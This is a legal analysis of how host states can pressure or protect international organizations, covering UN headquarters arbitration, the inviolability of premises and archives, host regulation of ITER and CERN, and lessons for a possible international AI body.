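On 2 March the General Assembly voted 143 to 0, with the United States not taking part, to ask the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. The Assembly used its general power under the UN Charter to request opinions, because Section 21(b) applies only when an arbitration is already under way.

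Nine days later the American mission informed the UN that the attorney general, Edwin Meese, had concluded that the act required him to close the PLO's office "irrespective of any obligations" under the headquarters agreement. It added that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. Meese explained in a letter to the PLO that the Supreme Court had held for more than a century that Congress could override a treaty in domestic law, and that he believed Congress had done so. On 22 March the Justice Department sued in the federal court in Manhattan to enforce the act. The government promised to leave the PLO's office open while the case was pending and argued that arbitration would be premature until the judge had ruled.

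The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on 26 April, less than eight weeks after the request. All fifteen judges, including the American judge Stephen Schwebel, agreed that the United States had to arbitrate. According to the Court's summary, *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the judges left it to the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would breach the headquarters agreement.

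The main question was whether a dispute existed. The United States had never contradicted the UN's reading of the agreement, and it had not yet closed the mission. The Court held that a dispute exists when one side protests that a treaty is being broken and the other goes ahead, even without offering a legal defence. It relied partly on its 1980 judgment about the American hostages in Tehran, a case the United States had brought and Iran had not defended. A dispute could exist before the contested decision was carried out. The UN also did not have to wait for the court in Manhattan, because section 21 was meant to settle disputes without going through domestic courts first. The Court also rejected the American view that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely", since such considerations could not override a treaty obligation.

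The United States still did not name an arbitrator. On 29 June 1988 the American lawsuit, *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, ended in a judgment against the government. Judge Edmund Palmieri accepted that Congress could override the headquarters agreement, but found that it had not clearly stated that intent in the act, which mentioned neither the agreement nor the UN mission. He therefore read the act as not applying to the mission. He also declined to order arbitration, which he treated as a matter for the executive branch. In late August the Reagan administration decided not to appeal, and the mission stayed open.

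The UN got the result it wanted, but not through section 21. The mission stayed open because an American judge interpreted an American statute narrowly. If Congress had written that the act applied despite the headquarters agreement, the same legal doctrine would have required the judge to enforce it, whatever the International Court of Justice had advised. The International Court's opinion may have made it more embarrassing for the US government to appeal, but it's hard to know how much weight it carried.

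### Why no visa dispute has reached arbitration

No visa dispute has gone to a section 21 tribunal, not even the refusal of Yasser Arafat's visa a few months after the Manhattan judgment. Russia called for arbitration in the 2023 debate, but it had not begun by September 2026. That month Kirill Logvinov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organizations, said he hoped the next Secretary-General would start the procedure, according to *Россия надеется, что новый генсек ООН запустит арбитраж по нарушениям США* (Николаев, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti.

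The usual public reason for holding back from arbitration is that talking works better. The European Union said in 2023 that good-faith dialogue remained the best way to find acceptable solutions, and Guterres promised in September 2026 to keep engaging with American authorities. The concessions of 2023 give this view some support. Section 21 also requires negotiation to fail before arbitration begins, so a host can point to continuing talks as a reason to wait. But in 1988 the Court accepted that a few weeks of fruitless contacts were enough. The UN's lawyers have been formally discussing the present complaints with the United States since 2019.

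Logvinov, a critic, paraphrased Guterres's attitude to arbitration as "possible, but what for?" A Secretary-General does have reasons to hesitate. The United States could refuse to name an arbitrator, as it did in 1988. If a tribunal did form, it would probably rule long after the meeting had taken place. It might also accept the American claim to a security exception, which would turn a practice the UN has contested for seventy years into a recognised right. A Secretary-General also has to work every day with the host, which is the UN's largest contributor. That probably plays some part, though a Secretary-General would be unlikely to say so in public.

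These are good reasons not to arbitrate over one late visa. They are weaker when the same problem returns each year, because a ruling on what section 11 means would apply to every later application. In 2023 Russia's delegate argued that continued delay gives the United States the impression that it can do as it likes, and he asked why section 21 was in the agreement at all. Russia has its own interest in the matter, but it seems right on this point. If the United States refused to appoint an arbitrator, the members would at least learn that the clause does not work.

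### The General Convention's stronger clause

Another legal route for the UN is Section 30 of the General Convention, which covers differences about the convention itself. If the difference is between the UN and a member, the UN requests an advisory opinion from the Court. The opinion is advisory in form, but both sides have agreed in advance that they must accept it "as decisive".

This removes the main weakness of section 21 because the host doesn't have to appoint anyone. A UN body with the power to request opinions can start the process by a vote, and the United States has no veto in the General Assembly. The UN used the clause against Malaysia after companies there sued a UN human rights expert for defamation over comments in a magazine interview. In 1999 the Court advised that he was immune from the suit and that Malaysia had to inform its courts of his immunity.

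States can avoid section 30 by entering a reservation when they join the convention, as China and Romania did. In 1989, the Court could still advise on Romania's treatment of a UN expert, Dumitru Mazilu, but only in an ordinary opinion that Romania had not agreed to treat as decisive. The United States joined in 1970 without a reservation to section 30.

Section 30 may therefore be the better route for some visa disputes. The convention exempts members' representatives from immigration restrictions, so the UN could argue that refusing a foreign minister a visa breaches the convention as well as the headquarters agreement. The security reservation that Congress attached to the headquarters agreement would also help the United States much less in a case about a different treaty. The United States would probably answer that visas belong under the headquarters agreement and its arbitration clause,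 and the outcome is uncertain. Still, it is odd that the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions press the Secretary-General to consider section 21 and do not mention section 30.

Even if the United Nations won, the exemption would not cover experts on mission or the delegates of an observer such as Palestine. A decisive opinion would bind the United States under international law, but American courts would still follow a later statute in which Congress clearly overrode the treaty.

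## What inviolability of premises and archives forbids, and how it fails

Inviolability protects an organization's building and the papers, computers and money inside it. Nearly every host accepts the rule, but it fails when a government openly breaks it or when someone gets the organization's information without entering the building.

### Staying out and keeping others out

Section 9 of the agreement between the United Nations and the United States bars every American official on duty, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", from entering the headquarters district without the Secretary-General's consent, and it makes no exception for an officer with a warrant. The Secretary-General can attach conditions to his consent, which is also required to serve court papers or seize private property in the district.

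Dikker Hupkes (2009), in *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations*, a study of organizations based in the Netherlands, finds that usually only the head of an organization, or someone the head has named, can consent to entry. A desk clerk who lets the police in after a fight in the lobby has probably not given valid consent. He adds that police should not refuse to help an organization that plainly wants them just because the wrong employee asked.

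Section 16 separately requires American police to keep crowds out of the district. A host can therefore break the agreement by entering, or by standing aside while a mob enters. The duty to stay out and the duty to protect can conflict, since police who expect an attack may want to search the building or post officers inside, and they need permission for both.

### Premises, property and archives

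The General Convention protects premises, property and archives separately, and an organization can have one protection without the others. The Nederlandse Taalunie, a Dutch-language body in The Hague, has inviolable archives but no treaty clause on its premises. Dikker Hupkes argues that customary law makes the premises of every international organization in the Netherlands inviolable, because states grant the protection so uniformly. In 1969, however, a Council of Europe committee thought that some purely technical organizations might need only inviolable archives.

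Most Dutch host agreements define premises by use, so they cover a new building once the organization works there, whoever owns it. In a shared building, they don't cover the floors that private companies occupy, and they usually don't cover the common lobby and stairs. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its opinion of 22 October 2025, advising that UNRWA's schools, clinics and hospital count as UN premises if their services are part of the agency's mandate. The UN decides whether a building is still its premises, even after losing control of it in a war, and other states may reject that decision only for "the most compelling reasons" (United Nations).

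The protection of property goes further. It applies to UN property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", including a truck in a repair shop, a bank balance, or a server in a contractor's building. The convention forbids "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference", whether by officials, courts or legislatures, so a parliament could breach it just by passing a law that transfers the property.

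Section 4 of the *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of the UN* (1946), the General Convention, covers archives, including documents that the UN holds but does not own. The drafters were thinking of paper, but the wording does not limit the section to paper.

### The land remains the host's territory

An embassy or the UN headquarters is still the host country's territory, not foreign soil as many people believe. Dikker Hupkes compares inviolability to a blanket laid over part of that territory. The host's law still applies under the blanket, but the host's officials may not lift it to enforce that law. If a demonstrator climbs an organization's fence in The Hague and smashes a window, he has committed a crime under Dutch law. The police can arrest him when he comes out, or inside if the organization agrees.

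Dikker Hupkes thinks an organization can displace local law with its own regulations only if its host agreement expressly grants that power, as the UN's does in New York. Most such regulations have replaced the host's inspections and enforcement without changing the substance of its law.

An organization's premises remain inviolable even if it shelters a fugitive, which the New York agreement forbids. The host has to persuade the organization to hand the person over or let the police in. This will frustrate a host that suspects wrongdoing inside, but if wrongdoing ended inviolability, a host could cancel the protection by making an accusation.

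### Fire, emergencies and national security

The usual test of a strict rule against entry is whether firefighters can enter without permission. Many Dutch agreements presume the organization's consent when a fire or other emergency needs prompt action, and several do so only if the authorities can't reach its head or a deputy in time. The agreements with the tribunals in The Hague and with Europol, the EU police agency, let the host enter in more cases, because they also presume consent when the authorities have "reasonable cause to believe" that an emergency has happened or is about to.

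The New York agreement has no such clause. Section 8 only preserves the "reasonable application of fire protection regulations", which concerns safety standards, not entry. Lawyers disagree about whether an exception is implied. One writer in the early 1950s thought it was, even for police who honestly believed someone was about to commit a crime inside. The 1963 convention on consulates presumes consent to entry in a fire, while the drafters of the 1961 convention on embassies debated a similar clause and rejected it.

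Dikker Hupkes concludes that the emergency exception exists only where the parties have written it down. This seems right, mainly because the host is the first to decide whether there is an emergency. Few organizations would object to a fire crew putting out a real fire, but an official could also report a suspected gas leak in order to look around. With a written clause, the parties can at least settle whom he must call first.

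National security clauses are more dangerous. A protocol on the European Patent Organisation provides that each state "retains the right to take all precautions necessary in the interests of its security". Switzerland's agreements with the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Intellectual Property Organization contain security clauses too, as does Canada's with the International Civil Aviation Organization. Read literally, the patent protocol lets a host enter whenever it decides its security requires entry. The Council of Europe's committee accepted that hosts should have such a right, but wanted them to consult the organization before using it.

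Dikker Hupkes calls these clauses an anomaly and writes that the Netherlands has not concluded any agreement containing one. But the Dutch agreement with the International Organization for Migration, which he quotes, preserves the government's right to take "all precautionary measures in the interests of its security". He reads the article as requiring the organization to cooperate, not as an exception to inviolability. That fits most of the article, but the last sentence is hard to read that way.

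### Open entry in East Jerusalem

In October 2025 the Court advised, by ten votes to one, that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises in East Jerusalem, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property from interference. The opinion answered most of the legal questions about UNRWA's buildings there.

Israel's main complaint was that UNRWA had abused its status. It accused UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In August 2024 the UN said nine of them might have done so and that it was ending their employment. The judges accepted that immunity is not a shield for such acts. But they advised that a member with a complaint has to cooperate with the UN's investigation and has "no right unilaterally to revoke" the protection. The Secretary-General can waive a person's immunity, and any remaining disagreement goes to the Court under section 30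 of the General Convention. Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, according to *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (UN News, 2025).

Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December 2025, Israeli police and municipal officials forced their way into UNRWA's compound in the Sheikh Jarrah district. Lazzarini (2025), then the agency's head, wrote that they brought trucks and forklifts, cut all communications, took furniture and IT equipment, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. According to The New Arab, the police told AFP that they were collecting a debt, while UNRWA said it was exempt from tax.

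Even if UNRWA had owed the money, the debt would not have justified the raid, because UN property cannot legally be seized even when the UN waives its immunity. A creditor has to negotiate or use whatever settlement procedure the UN offers.

Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the entry the same day and asked Israel to restore the compound's inviolability (United Nations (2025)). Israel had meanwhile amended its law to ban electricity and water supplies to UNRWA's facilities, according to The New Arab's *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to ICJ over UNRWA actions*. On 8 January 2026 Guterres warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that he could take the matter to the Court unless Israel repealed its laws against the agency and returned what it had seized (Nichols (2026)). Section 30 of the General Convention offers a way to do this, because Israel joined the Convention in 1949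 without reservations.

The letter did not stop the seizures. In August 2026 UNRWA accused Jerusalem's municipality of taking over its facilities in Shuafat. The municipality disputed this and said it planned to open schools on the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*. On 25 August the UN said Israeli forces had entered the Kalandia Training Centre, one of the UN's oldest vocational schools for Palestinian refugees, and had stayed and begun works while UNRWA staff were there. Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026) reports that Guterres demanded the centre back.

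Netanyahu justified the seizure by saying that UNRWA employees were involved in terrorism and the October 2023 attack (i24NEWS, *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem*, 2026). The Court had said that a member must take such accusations through the UN's procedures. Twelve countries, eight of them in the European Union, called the action unlawful (Benari, *12 countries condemn Israel over UNRWA center evacuation in Jerusalem*, 2026). A senior UNRWA official described the centre as the agency's last major facility in the city (Middle East Monitor, *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem*, 2026). Ten months after a nearly unanimous opinion in its favour, UNRWA had received statements of support but had lost its main buildings in Jerusalem and the equipment taken from its compound.

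A state that hosts an organization by agreement might have a stronger case than Israel did. The Court noted that the UN's presence on a state's own territory depends on that state's consent, and that Israel could not rely on this in East Jerusalem because it has no sovereignty there. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Protecting UNRWA* (2026), Wang Sijie criticises the judges for not addressing Israel's termination of a 1967 agreement in which it had promised to help UNRWA operate. Wang argues that Israel could not end that agreement alone, and that UNRWA would keep its immunities under the General Convention even if it could. The second point matters more for other organizations, because it implies that a host that withdraws its consent may be able to make an organization leave but still has no right to seize its computers.

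### Seizure by an armed group in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north. Most states don't recognise them as Yemen's government, and they never signed the General Convention. The Court's opinion on Gaza suggests that they should still respect UN premises, because it extends the duty to "all parties to the hostilities". In practice, the UN can do little to enforce that duty.

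In October 2025 Houthi forces raided a UN compound in Sanaa, held about twenty staff inside, and took phones, computers and servers, according to UN officials. In September 2026 they seized a shared UN aid compound in the port of Mokha. The eight Yemeni staff in the area had already left for safer towns, but the UN lost control of some of the facilities and fuel (Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026)).

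The harm to staff has been worse than the harm to buildings. In mid-2026 the UN was demanding that the Houthis release 73 of its employees, according to NewsYemen's *الأمم المتحدة تطالب الحوثيين بالإفراج الفوري عن 73 موظفًا لديها*. On 23 August the Houthis sent a UN employee, a UN consultant and at least four other detainees to a criminal prosecutor in Sanaa, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). Mohammad al-Shami of the UN Human Rights Office, whom the Houthis had held since June 2024, died in custody. His relatives learned of his death more than a month later, and the UN demanded an inquiry (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Demands Probe into Death of Its Employee in Houthi Custody* (2026)).

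These detentions also put archives at risk, because captors can try to force staff to give up their passwords even if the organization encrypted its servers before a raid.

### A police search with a court order

The Slovenian case is much milder, because the police acted under judicial orders in an ordinary criminal investigation. On 6 July 2016 they searched the central bank in Ljubljana because they suspected several officials, including the governor, of abusing their positions when Slovenia restructured a commercial bank in 2013. They took the governor's emails, the files on his computers and papers from his office, mostly from 2012 to 2014.

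The governor also worked within the system of central banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) leads, so his files included ECB business. The ECB is an EU institution in Frankfurt, and a protocol to the EU treaties makes EU archives inviolable in much the same terms as the General Convention. The ECB's president protested on the day of the search. The Slovenian authorities answered that they had taken the files from a national bank in a national investigation, and that the files were not ECB archives.

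The European Commission sued Slovenia in April 2019, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 17 December 2020 in *Commission v Slovenia*. It held that the ECB's archives include documents, on paper or on a computer, that national central banks hold for their shared tasks. Slovenia had broken the protocol by seizing them without the ECB's agreement, even though it had domestic court orders. It had also failed to cooperate afterwards, because it did not let the ECB identify its documents among the seized material so that Slovenia could return them.

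Slovenia worried that this would let criminals hide evidence in EU files. The judges thought the risk was manageable because investigators can ask the ECB for access and the ECB has a duty to cooperate. This is sensible, but it requires the police to notify an institution whose colleagues they are investigating.

The ECB lost control of confidential files, and about four and a half years later a court declared that Slovenia had broken the law but did not fine it. Slovenia could return the files, but that wouldn't undo what investigators had learned from them. The ECB was also unusually well placed, because it had a court whose jurisdiction Slovenia could not refuse and a Commission willing to sue, and most international organizations have neither.

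A domestic court can sometimes act first. When police in the Philippines obtained a search warrant against a World Health Organization official accused of abusing his privileges, the country's Supreme Court cancelled it. Wang cites the case to show that complaints about immunity belong with the foreign ministry, not a criminal court. The remedy worked because the host's judges were willing to respect the immunity, and no treaty can guarantee that judges will do so.

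### Listening without going in

A government that only wants information can get it without entering the building. In March 2003 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, published a leaked memo from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. In it, the agency asked for British help in monitoring the delegations of undecided Security Council members before an expected vote on Iraq. A year later Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said she had read transcripts of Secretary-General Kofi Annan's conversations.

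In August 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012. Two years later the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that AT&T had helped carry out a secret court order to tap all internet traffic at the headquarters of the UN, which was its customer. If the report is accurate, the host country got access to the UN's traffic through a supplier, with a judge's approval, and didn't have to enter UN premises.

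The United States would have a weak argument if it claimed that copying a signal from a cable outside the district leaves UN property untouched. The convention bans "any other form of interference", and inviolable archives would give little protection if the host could read everything as the UN sent it. But no international court seems to have ruled on the point. The UN would also struggle to prove the facts, because intelligence agencies rarely confirm what they collect.

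About two months after the 2013 *Der Spiegel* report, a UN spokesman said American authorities had given an assurance that they were not monitoring UN communications and would not do so in future. This remedy did not cover the past, and the UN had no way to check it. In April 2023 the press reported on leaked American documents that appeared to describe Guterres's private conversations, and the UN complained formally to the United States. An organization can at least list what is missing after a raid, but it usually doesn't know what a host has learned through surveillance or how long the host was listening.

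### A leaked copy in court

Sometimes a document gets out through someone other than the host. The UK Supreme Court considered how far such a document is still protected when Olivier Bancoult, a leader of the Chagos islanders, sued the British government. Britain had removed the islanders from their Indian Ocean homes around 1970 to make room for an American base. In 2010 it declared a marine reserve around the islands and banned fishing there. Bancoult argued that the reserve's real purpose was to stop the islanders from returning.

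His best evidence was a May 2009 cable from the American embassy in London to Washington, which WikiLeaks later published. According to the cable, a British official had told American diplomats that the reserve would in effect end the islanders' claims to resettle. In 2013 the trial judges refused to admit the cable, because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are.

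On 8 February 2018 the Supreme Court held that the leaked cable should have been admitted as evidence, because nobody had shown that the copy came from the embassy's archive. It could have come from Washington or another recipient. According to the leading judgment, worldwide publication had ended the cable's protection in any case. Bancoult still lost, because most of the judges thought the cable would not have changed the result. The United States had lost the cable's confidentiality by the end of 2010, and the ruling more than seven years later did not restore it.

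*Bancoult* is about an embassy, but the General Convention protects UN archives in similar words. An older English case is about an organization, the International Tin Council in London. After the council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors wanted to use its documents in court. The House of Lords held that papers the council had properly given to outsiders were no longer protected. Papers taken or passed on without permission stayed inviolable, because a court that admitted them would be helping to violate the council's privacy.

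Together, the two cases mean that an English court will probably exclude a stolen document while it is still mostly secret and admit it once anyone can find it online. Inviolability binds only governments and their courts, so it gives an organization no claim against a stranger who downloads the file. That may be tolerable for an old cable, but it would be much worse for model weights, because a stolen copy works as well as the original.

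## Host law that still applies to an immune organization

An organization can keep the host's police out of its building, but it still depends on people outside who must obey the host's law. It needs permits, electricity, a bank and software, and in some countries it may have to answer lawsuits. A host can use any of these to pressure the organization without violating its inviolability.

### Local law in the New York district

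American law normally applies in the UN headquarters district under section 7 of the agreement between the United Nations and the United States, but section 8 allows the UN to override it there with its own regulations. In 1986, for example, the General Assembly used this power to cap the damages that people could claim from the UN for accidents in the district.

A disputed UN regulation stays in force until arbitrators decide, so an American refusal to name an arbitrator would leave it in force indefinitely. In a visa dispute, by contrast, the United States benefits if no tribunal forms, because the delegate stays out of the country.

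But a regulation has no effect outside the district, so the UN can't use one to change the law that governs a power company, a bank or a software supplier.

For electricity and other public services, the UN has to rely on section 17, which promises to treat its needs as equal to the "similar needs" of essential American agencies. This comparison works for an office building, because the government has many of its own, but it's much harder to apply to a large machine. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border, was designed to use about 120 megawatts, roughly as much as all the households in Geneva, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009). No ordinary ministry has a similar need, so a host with the New York wording could cut off such a machine in a cold winter and truthfully say that it had treated its own agencies no better.

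The host may also have good reasons to restrict an organization's electricity. In 2022, when Europe was short of energy, CERN chose to end the year's accelerator run two weeks early to save electricity. An AI training run would be an equally obvious candidate for switching off, so an AI body would need the host to promise it a stated amount of power instead of equal treatment.

### The French regulator and the ITER reactor

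ITER is an international organization that is building an experimental fusion reactor at Cadarache in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community). The reactor will contain radioactive tritium, and neutrons will make its walls radioactive, so the members accepted from the start that French safety law would apply.

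The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006) accompanies the treaty that set up the organization. Under Article 14, ITER "shall observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, the environment and several related subjects. Other clauses close the obvious escape routes:

- Under Article 12(4), ITER's immunities do not reduce its duty to obey these laws.
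- Article 7(6) forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, but "without prejudice to Article 14".
- Under Article 6(9), the members' council cannot decide an issue related to Article 14 unless Euratom, which the treaty calls the Host Party, agrees.

ITER's site is inviolable, but its headquarters agreement with France lets the two sign protocols allowing inspections there, and they have done so for labour inspections, according to the ITER Organization. If ITER and a member disagree about the treaty, they must consult and can ask for mediation. They can go to arbitration only if both agree.

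France's nuclear regulator at the time, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), approved the reactor's design in 2012. In November 2013 it set a "hold point", which meant that ITER needed ASN's approval before it could start assembling the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel, inside its outer casing. The critical step was welding together the sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the machine, because the welds would be very hard to undo.

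ITER asked for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN (2022) refused on 25 January 2022 for technical reasons. ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the maximum used in its design. Its maps of radiation levels did not show that workers would be safe in nearby rooms. It had not finished designing the shielding, and heavier shielding would put more weight on the concrete slab under the reactor. Its model of the slab left out recent changes in weight, a very severe earthquake, and the fact that the slab had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions, so ITER couldn't be sure that its welding method would work.

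ASN told ITER to do no work on the faulty sections that it could not easily undo. It also recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

ITER described the decision more mildly. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety and quality department, called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation. Perrier said that the decision had not affected the assembly schedule so far and that ITER hoped to provide key answers by the middle of the year. The problems took much longer to solve. ASN reported that ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit in May 2022 but took it out again in 2023 for repairs.

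By the end of 2025, three of the nine sections were in the pit, but ITER still could not weld them without permission from ASNR, the agency that had succeeded ASN that year. ITER planned to apply in 2026. It had already submitted a file on radiation protection and the reactor's supports but still had to submit one on the vessel itself, according to *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), by ITER's director-general. He wrote that the project now planned instead to weld all nine sections together once they were in place. Under the new schedule, experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main fusion tests, start in 2039.

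The regulator did not cause all of this delay. *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (Physics Today, May 2022) also blamed labour disputes and late deliveries during the pandemic. ITER later found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes and had to replace them. The sections would have needed repair whatever ASN decided, and the repairs would probably have been much harder if ITER had already welded them. There is no sign that France used the permit to get something else from the other members, and on this evidence the hold point served its safety purpose.

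Still, one national agency stopped the central step of a project that seven members were paying for, and the other members could not overrule it by vote. The agency will have more such decisions to make, because ITER has proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. ASN thought this approach suited an experimental project, but warned that ITER could build the reactor and then find that it couldn't prove a later phase safe.

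Relations have eased since then. In April 2026 ASNR agreed that French and European rules on pressure equipment should not apply to the vacuum vessel, because magnetic forces strain it far more than water pressure does. The ITER Organization welcomed the decision in *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) as important for the project's timely progress. The vessel remains subject to nuclear safety oversight. The exemption shows how much discretion a regulator has when existing rules fit a new machine badly. An AI body that accepted its host's safety law would be subject to the same discretion, with even less settled practice to guide the regulator, and a host that wanted to slow the body down could use real technical doubts as a pretext.

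### Lawsuits in American courts

Organizations that depend on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 for their immunity in the United States have only the immunity from suit that foreign governments have. The act also protects their archives and makes their property immune from search and confiscation. It covers public international organizations that the United States participates in and that the president has designated by executive order, including the UN, the World Health Organization and ITER.

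The president can withhold or limit any of these benefits for a particular organization. The president can also cancel its designation altogether, because it has abused its privileges or "for any other reason". No court or other member has to agree, so an organization without a treaty to protect it can lose its American protection whenever the president decides to end it.

Presidents do not seem to have used this power as a punishment. The code lists eleven organizations that have lost their designation, and most had closed or been replaced. The Organization of African Unity, for example, came off the list in 2005, when President George W. Bush added its successor, the African Union. The UN would keep its rights under the General Convention and its headquarters agreement even if a president removed it from the list. A newer body protected only by the statute would have no such rights. It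 might also lose its protection if the United States left, since the statute's definition of an international organization requires American participation.

The Supreme Court weakened the statute's protection in 2019. Residents of Gujarat, in western India, had sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies. They said pollution from a coal-fired power station that the IFC had helped finance had harmed their fishing and farming. The IFC, which has its headquarters in Washington, claimed complete immunity.

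The case depended on whether to measure the immunity of foreign governments as of 1945 or as of the present. The IFC wanted the 1945 rule, under which immunity was, in the Court's words, "virtually absolute". The residents wanted the current rule, which since the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 has let people sue foreign governments in American courts over their commercial activities. The American government supported the residents, as SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* and its related coverage explain. On 27 February 2019 the Court ruled for the residents by seven votes to one, with Justice Stephen Breyer dissenting. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the statute ties the immunity of organizations to the immunity foreign governments have today.

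The ruling allowed fewer suits than it first appeared to. A suit under the commercial exception must be based on commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States. When the residents' case went back to the lower courts, they dismissed it without a trial because the harm came mainly from how the plant was built and run in India. An organization's founding treaty can also give it broader immunity than the statute does.

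An AI body based in the United States would find it harder to argue that its conduct took place abroad. It would buy chips, rent buildings and perhaps sell access to its models in the United States, and a court could easily call these activities commercial. An unpaid supplier should have some way to recover its money. But if the body's immunity came only from the statute, a competitor or an advocacy group could also sue and ask the judge to order the body to hand over technical documents. It might then have to argue in an American court that its archives are inviolable.

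### When a bank or software company stops serving a customer

In 2010 JPMorgan Chase told UN missions in New York that it would close their accounts. In a General Assembly debate that November, some delegations asked the Host Country Committee to get an explanation from the bank, according to the United Nations. A mission without a bank account has trouble paying its rent and staff, even though its ambassador has immunity.

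American banks must check their customers for money laundering and sanctions violations, and they risk large fines if they miss something. A small embassy account earns little, so a bank may reasonably decide to close it rather than take the risk. The government doesn't have to order the closure and may not want it. The headquarters agreement helps very little, because it places duties on American authorities, not banks. Section 17 also doesn't name banking in its list of services. The list ends with "et cetera", so the UN could argue that banking is included, but every service named is a utility or a municipal service.

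A government can also apply this pressure deliberately, even to an organization on another continent. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, is based in The Hague, and the United States has never joined it. In February 2025, three months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Donald Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in its investigations of Americans or of allies such as Israel. The order freezes the American property of anyone on the sanctions list and forbids Americans to provide them with money, goods or services.

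Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person listed. The United States added judges and deputy prosecutors in June, August and December. At the start of 2026, eight judges and three prosecutors were on the list.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both accounts can be true, since the sanctions applied to Khan, not the ICC. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who was also sanctioned, later told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his online accounts and an American website had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some European banks also avoid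 sanctioned customers because the banks need access to the dollar system.

The court began to prepare for broader sanctions. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the United States was considering sanctions on the whole institution and that the court had paid staff in advance for the rest of the year. The following month the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. Sanctions on the entire court would be much more damaging than the existing ones, because American suppliers would need the US Treasury's permission to keep serving it.

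American officials did not have to enter the court's building, or even the Netherlands, to do any of this. The Dutch host agreement could not prevent it, because the United States is not a party to that agreement. A European Union law forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but by the end of 2025 the EU had not extended it to the measures against the court. Even if the EU did so, the law could not make an American company break American law.

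Moving an organization away from a powerful state therefore protects it from that state's police and border guards, but not from the state's control over suppliers. An AI body would be unusually exposed to this control because it would probably depend on a few companies for software and cloud services, and on chips that governments can restrict through export controls.

### The danger of too much immunity

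A host can also have too little power over an organization. An organization with complete immunity could do something dangerous, and perhaps no court could stop it. Johnson, a law professor, examined this problem through the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider.

Before CERN started the collider, a few people asked courts to stop it because they feared its collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN is immune from legal process in both of its host countries, France and Switzerland. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one suit for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson explains that jurisdictional obstacles kept every case from reaching a ruling on whether the collider was safe.

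Johnson thought a hearing would have been difficult. A judge would have had to weigh an unlikely but unlimited harm against the loss of a great experiment. The judge would also have needed expert help with the physics, and almost every qualified expert had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in the survival of the planet.

The fear about black holes was almost certainly wrong. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies for billions of years at higher energies than the collider's, and the collider has since run for years without harm. It would also be bad if any frightened person could halt a major laboratory by finding a willing judge. Johnson's stronger point is that, with the courts out of reach, the decision was left mainly to CERN and its council, made up of the governments that were paying for the machine. They were right about the collider, but the same arrangement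 would have protected them if they had been wrong. Johnson lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to the next such case.

The members of an AI body might therefore want someone outside it to have the power to stop a training run. ITER's treaty gives the host's regulator a comparable power, which is a safeguard but also gives the host leverage over the project.

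CERN and its two hosts took a middle course in 2010, when they negotiated an agreement on radiation protection and safety, with rules adapted to CERN's needs and a framework for the three parties to work together. According to CERN's *Tripartite agreement*, the aim was to ensure best practice in its facilities while helping the organization to function. Two hosts are less likely than one to misuse a safety rule for their own ends, although here they are also CERN members and help to pay for its machines. The agreement concerns facilities that use ionising radiation, so it probably wouldn't have given either government a clear right to stop the collider over a disputed theory about black holes.

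## Moving a meeting or a headquarters to another country

An organization has few ways to punish its host, but it can move elsewhere and take the business and status of hosting with it. The threat to move works only if the host believes it, and it is much harder to believe about a whole headquarters than about one speech or a short meeting.

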